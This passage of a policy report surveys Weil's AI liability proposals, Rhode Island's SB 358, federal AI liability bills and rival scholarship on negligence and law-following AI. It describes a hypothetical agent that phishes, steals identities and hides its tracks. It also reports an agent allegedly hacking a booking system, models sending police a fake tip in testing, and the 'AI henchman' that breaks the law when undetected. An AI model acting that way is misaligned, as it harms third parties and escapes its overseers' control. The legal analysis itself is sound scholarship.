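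They also disagreed about a specific bill, Rhode Island's SB 358, which Weil helped design. To explain the bill, he gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks without step-by-step direction, to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it covers its tracks. The user did nothing wrong and couldn't have found out what the agent was doing. Under existing law, the victims would have to prove that the developer was negligent, which may be impossible if nobody knows how to prevent such behavior.

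Under SB 358, the developer would be liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort had a human done it, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended that conduct or had reason to foresee it. This is narrower than strict liability for everything a system does, because it covers only conduct that would be wrongful in a person.

Many torts depend on what the wrongdoer intended or knew, and people disagree about whether an AI system can intend anything. The bill addresses this with a presumption. If a judge or jury would infer a particular state of mind from a human's conduct, they should infer the same from similar conduct by an AI system, unless the developer rebuts the inference. A court could then apply the law of fraud to the phishing agent without deciding whether it can have intentions.

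Weil sees an argument for federal rather than state liability rules, because they would be more consistent and easier to coordinate with insurance and testing requirements. He objected to the moratorium because it removed state liability without replacing it, and he didn't trust Congress to fill the gap.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, but narrower pre-emption proposals soon followed. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft covered state laws "targeting the development of AI models". An ordinary negligence suit would probably still be allowed under that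 wording, since negligence law applies to everyone. A statute like SB 358 would be more likely to be pre-empted, although its supporters could argue that it concerns what models do rather than how companies develop them.

A Senate draft in September came closer to the exchange Weil might accept. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would override state AI laws but give AI companies a legal duty of care. If that duty required only reasonable care, the victims of the phishing agent would have the same trouble proving their case.

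Two days after that report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to the Senate asking it to let states go beyond any federal standard. Their minimum terms also included binding safety rules and mandatory independent audits, but not liability. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that, by December, none of the three main frontier AI bills before Congress would pre-empt stronger state laws. Trahan, who co-wrote the June draft, sponsors one of them.

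### AI agents and the bills in Congress

By October 2026, the Trump administration was presenting liability as an alternative to regulation. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

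Weil agrees with the principle but thinks existing law doesn't put it into practice. The Next Web's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear, Bloomberg says* (2026) quotes his warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet under current law "no one could be liable". For example, the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. The article lists Weil as a law professor at the University of Houston rather than Touro, which may be a mistake or mean that he has moved.

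That year, an AI agent in Australia allegedly hacked a booking system to get its user into a full fitness class. The same year, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing, and more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Weil responded to the debate in an October 30 article in Just Security. According to its summary, three changes would make AI companies accountable for the conduct of their systems and for catastrophic risks.

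Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts will go as far as Weil wants. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, he says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Courts have traditionally considered an activity's value to the community when deciding whether it is abnormally dangerous. Without strict liability, victims would have to show that a company was careless in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model, which is difficult while the industry is still working out what careful practice is.

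Like Calo, Weil doesn't expect courts to adopt strict liability unprompted, so the two differ mainly about how much negligence liability can achieve. Calo thinks it can still push companies toward better testing and controls, as he says it has in computer security. His view of that field is more hopeful than that of Schwarcz and Wolff, who drew their warning from it.

Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that victims don't always need to see inside a system to prove fault. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. The inference is persuasive because people know a properly made car would stop. It's less persuasive for the phishing agent if no developer yet knows how to build an agent that reliably won't steal.

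Congress has several proposals that would change the rules, and they differ in how much a victim would have to prove:

- **The AI LEAD Act**, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. A one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee presents liability as an incentive to design safe products without prescribing how, which is close to Weil's reasoning. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could all sue.
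- **A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn** would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers, while pre-empting state AI frameworks. She had not formally introduced it when a law firm described it in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* in March 2026.
- **The AI Agent Accountability Act**, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A victim would apparently still have to show that the limits were unreasonable.
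- **The CLAIM Act**, short for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct, is a discussion draft that Trahan released on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service's *Trahan Unveils CLAIM Act Discussion Draft to Hold AI Developers Accountable* (2026). It would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.
- **The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Hashim and colleagues report that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

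The CLAIM and SAFE AI drafts most resemble SB 358 because they deal with harm that a developer neither intended nor carelessly allowed. The resemblance doesn't show that Weil worked on either draft. The SAFE AI draft departs from his approach by combining liability with heavy regulation. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models. Both were still discussion drafts in early December 2026, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start if Congress passed it.

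## How his work compares with that of his colleagues

Weil's colleagues mostly work on rules that apply before anyone gets hurt. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the full case for AI agents that refuse illegal actions. In July 2024, Charlie Bullock and colleagues published a report on the powers US agencies already have over frontier AI. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the available tools without choosing between them. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) is closest to Weil's subject. It defends negligence liability and responds to Weil by name.

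| Work | Proposal | When it acts | Who enforces it | Relation to liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weil | Strict liability, compulsory insurance, punitive damages | After harm, except for the insurance | Victims and courts | Makes it the main tool |
| O'Keefe and colleagues | Agents that refuse to break the law | Before harm in high-stakes uses, otherwise partly after | Regulators and courts | Complements it |
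| Bullock and colleagues | None needed: a survey of existing powers | Mostly before harm | Federal agencies | Doesn't need it |
| Curl and Rozenshtein | A framework for choosing policies | Either | Depends on the policy | Neutral |
| Ramakrishnan | Reformed negligence, plus regulation | Both | Victims, courts and regulators | Supports it, but not Weil's version |

### Designing agents to obey the law

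O'Keefe first set out the idea in 2022, in posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. According to LawAI, he led the Policy Frontiers team at OpenAI before becoming the institute's Director of Research. His co-authors on the 2025 article include Winter, who directs the institute and teaches law and AI at Cambridge, and Janna Tay, a research scholar there.

Weil's phishing agent is what O'Keefe and his co-authors call an "AI henchman". It is loyal to its user, and it breaks the law when that helps and it expects to get away with it. A law-following agent given the same task would look for a legal business and would refuse an order to send phishing emails.

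Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this translation is unnecessary, because current models can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability. They would start with the core of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, and might let an agent take some legal risks. The law would treat the agent as a "legal actor", which has duties but not necessarily rights. They compare the agent to a knife that could sense a coming murder and retract its blade. Requiring the knife to do so would be reasonable, even though it isn't a person.

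An agent that has duties but no right to own property can't pay, so the money must come from a person or a company. O'Keefe and his co-authors insist that an agent's duties don't excuse its developer or user, but leave open which of them should pay. A legislature could require developers to take reasonable care, make whoever deploys a lawless agent strictly liable, or penalize people who knowingly use one.

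Another of their options would make a developer liable if its agent was not law-following, broke a legal duty and caused harm. They cite a Rhode Island House bill, H 5224, as a similar proposal. Its terms closely match those of SB 358, the bill Weil helped design.

The first condition can determine whether a developer has to pay. Suppose an agent obeys the law in 9,999 tasks out of 10,000 and steals $50,000 in the other one. If a court considers that agent law-following, its developer owes nothing under this option. Under SB 358, the developer would pay unless the user intended the theft or had reason to foresee it. O'Keefe and his co-authors expect even law-following agents to break the law occasionally, but they treat liability for those cases as a separate question.

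They also identify a weakness in relying on liability alone. A user that must pay for its henchman's torts has a reason to avoid the ones that victims can easily detect and trace, but much less reason to avoid the rest. Weil's punitive damages don't solve this, because he designed them to cover catastrophes too large to pay for, not thefts that nobody notices.

The two approaches complement each other best in government. Weil concedes that liability has little effect on governments, and O'Keefe and his co-authors think their case is strongest there, since an AI henchman might carry out unlawful orders that a human official would refuse. They would require an AI agent to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before an agency could use it in a high-stakes role. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) made the same case to a wider audience in Lawfare. They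 are less sure about private companies, because badly designed approval rules could hold back innovation and restrict personal liberty.

The proposal for law-following AI needs a technical ability that Weil doubts developers have. If they don't know how to build an agent that reliably won't steal, they can't build one that reliably follows the law. Testing agents also helps only if they behave the same way in use. Liability would still give victims a claim if a test was wrong, so law-following AI needs something like Weil's approach as a backstop.

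### Existing powers and a map of the options

Bullock and his colleagues considered what the government could do about frontier AI under existing statutes. Regulators with these powers don't have to wait for a victim to sue, which is an advantage for the risks Weil's approach handles worst, such as a system that causes a catastrophe with no smaller incident beforehand.

But these powers depend heavily on who is president. In October 2023 President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their largest training runs and their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Tort law doesn't change when a new president takes office, although Congress can still displace it.

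Justin Curl, a Harvard law student, was lead author on *Mapping AI Policy*, which he wrote with Rozenshtein, one of LawAI's two Visiting Senior Fellows. They wrote it for lawmakers who face a large number of proposals. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. *Mapping AI Policy* sorts policies by the harm they address, the design choices behind them, and the actor they target, from chip makers to end users.

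Weil's proposal covers a small part of this map. It targets model developers, mostly responds after harm, and barely addresses problems such as biased hiring software or job losses. Two of Curl and Rozenshtein's design factors help show its strengths and weaknesses. One is to put responsibility on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. SB 358 does this for the phishing agent, since the user couldn't have known what it was doing. The other is the choice between certain penalties and severe ones. Weil's punitive damages are severe but far from certain, because they require both a warning shot and a court willing to award them.

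Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that unclear liability rules could make models less useful, for instance by leading them to refuse sensitive questions. Ramakrishnan bases much of his case against strict liability on a similar worry.

### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

Ramakrishnan was one of the three Lawfare authors Weil replied to in 2024. Ramakrishnan has written twice with LawAI staff, but his 2025 and 2026 articles both list him only as a Yale professor, so he seems to collaborate with the institute rather than belong to it.

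He thinks negligence should be the main form of liability for frontier AI because it covers almost everything a developer does and lets courts weigh benefits as well as risks. He doesn't think liability is enough, and calls for regulators or neutral experts to check developers' safety work before harm occurs.

His main objection to product liability is that it applies only when a company sells or distributes something. Suppose a developer stores a model carelessly and a terrorist steals it, or an unreleased model that the developer uses as its own sales agent encourages a delusional man to attack his brother. The developer has sold nothing in either case, so the victims could sue for negligence but not under product liability. Ramakrishnan notes that Weil has pointed out the same gaps.

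He also objects that product liability focuses on customers. When a bombing victim sued the manufacturer of the fertilizer used in the bomb, a federal appeals court rejected her claim because she couldn't show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Weil should find this objection persuasive, since he cares most about people who never chose to use the product.

Vicarious liability makes employers pay for torts their employees commit at work, and some scholars would make developers pay for their models' torts in the same way. Ramakrishnan finds gaps in this approach too. If an agent sent to buy party supplies defrauds someone in an unrelated conversation, it is arguably acting outside its job. A model that a stranger has downloaded is no longer working for its developer.

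The rule could also produce arbitrary results. Suppose a user tells one chatbot that she is suicidal, and a week later asks another chatbot from the same company about tall buildings nearby. Nothing in the second conversation suggests a risk, so answering isn't careless, and the company might escape liability it would have faced if she had returned to the first chatbot. Ramakrishnan would ask whether the company should have connected the two conversations. SB 358 has the same weakness here, because it also starts from whether the model's conduct would be a tort if a person did the same.

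Ramakrishnan would reform negligence law in two ways. Developers would owe a duty of care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them, even when the harm is purely financial or emotional. Victims could get their case to a jury by showing that a model had clearly malfunctioned, without having to identify the precaution the company missed.

Both changes would help the phishing agent's victims and bring Ramakrishnan's position close to Weil's. Unlike Weil, though, Ramakrishnan would still let the developer win by persuading the jury that it had been careful.

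#### The argument over strict liability

In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a draft from July 2026, Weil repeats his argument that negligence fails when no precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the system can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no AI developer that had defended itself in court by calling its model's dangerous behavior unpredictable. OpenAI, for example, has instead said it tested its model thoroughly.

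This weakens Weil's claim that negligence can't reach the decision to release a system, but it doesn't remove the need to choose between the two rules. Suppose a system brings $500 million of benefits and $200 million of expected harm that nobody knows how to reduce. Releasing it may well be reasonable. If so, its victims would get nothing under negligence, whereas Weil would make the developer pay them.

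Ramakrishnan answers that developers would then hold back useful features. A company that had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine might train its model to refuse questions about doses. Weil proposes subsidizing the benefits, but a general subsidy wouldn't change this decision, because the company would get the money whether or not the model answered. The government would have to pay for particular kinds of answers, which Ramakrishnan reasonably considers impractical.

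He also argues that negligence works better when a company can't afford the harm it might cause. In one of his examples, a company worth $5 billion has a system that could do $200 billion of damage, and it can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns follow from his figures:

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Company's expected loss if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
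| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the company would choose the basic program, which would cost it $60 million including its expected loss, compared with $75 million and $205 million for the others. Under negligence, it could avoid liability by taking reasonable care, so Ramakrishnan expects it to do more.

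His figures only partly support his argument. If courts accepted the advanced program as reasonable care, the company would buy it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. But a court weighing costs against benefits should demand the comprehensive program, which costs another $150 million and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. It would then be cheaper for the company to keep the basic program and risk bankruptcy.

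Weil's insurance requirement could do better, because it increases the amount at stake. If premiums matched the risk, the comprehensive program would become the company's cheapest choice once it had to cover about $37.5 billion of harm. But in 2024 Weil put the largest available policy at roughly $10 billion, so neither rule solves the problem without regulation or a larger insurance market.

Under both rules, companies that expect lawsuits have a reason not to investigate their own systems, because evidence of danger helps plaintiffs. This is Ramakrishnan's most worrying point. Strict liability could also encourage riskier releases, because the victims of a cyberattack may never prove which openly released model the attacker used, whereas a company that provides access through its own servers can keep records. Under negligence, an unjustified open release would at least count against the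 company if the victims did trace the attack. Weil has already conceded that open releases may need direct regulation.

### Weil's standing among researchers

Weil's clearest collaboration at the institute is with Mackenzie Arnold, who co-wrote the California comments with him. The comments are Weil's most prominent submission under the institute's name. Arnold is LawAI's Director of US Policy and formerly clerked on the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court.

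Several other researchers have consulted Weil. Curl and Rozenshtein thank twelve people, including Weil and Bullock, for comments and discussions. Such acknowledgments are little evidence of agreement, since Ramakrishnan thanks Weil in a much longer list but rejects his main proposal, and Trout, another critic, has also thanked him.

Ramakrishnan's citations are better evidence of Weil's standing. He writes that most supporters of strict liability have not dealt with the misuse of general-purpose models, and he names Weil and Renee Henson as exceptions. He also answers Weil's arguments on several points, so scholars who want to defend negligence for frontier AI evidently think they have to respond to Weil. He cites another article by Weil, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which is due in the Oregon Law Review in 2027 and is probably a revised version of the January 2024 paper.

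He is less visible in the institute's work on law-following AI. O'Keefe and his co-authors thank Arbel, Rozenshtein and Salib for their help with the 2025 article, but not Weil. More than forty scholars attended a workshop on the subject in August 2025, according to LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). The report lists 32 authors, including Arbel and Salib, as well as Schwarcz and Frazier, who have both argued against positions Weil holds. It does not list Weil, though he may have attended, since not every attendee became an author.

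Weil's connection with Arbel is mostly institutional. Arbel co-directs the Center for Law & AI Risk and lists liability among his research subjects, but his LawAI page mentions no work with Weil.
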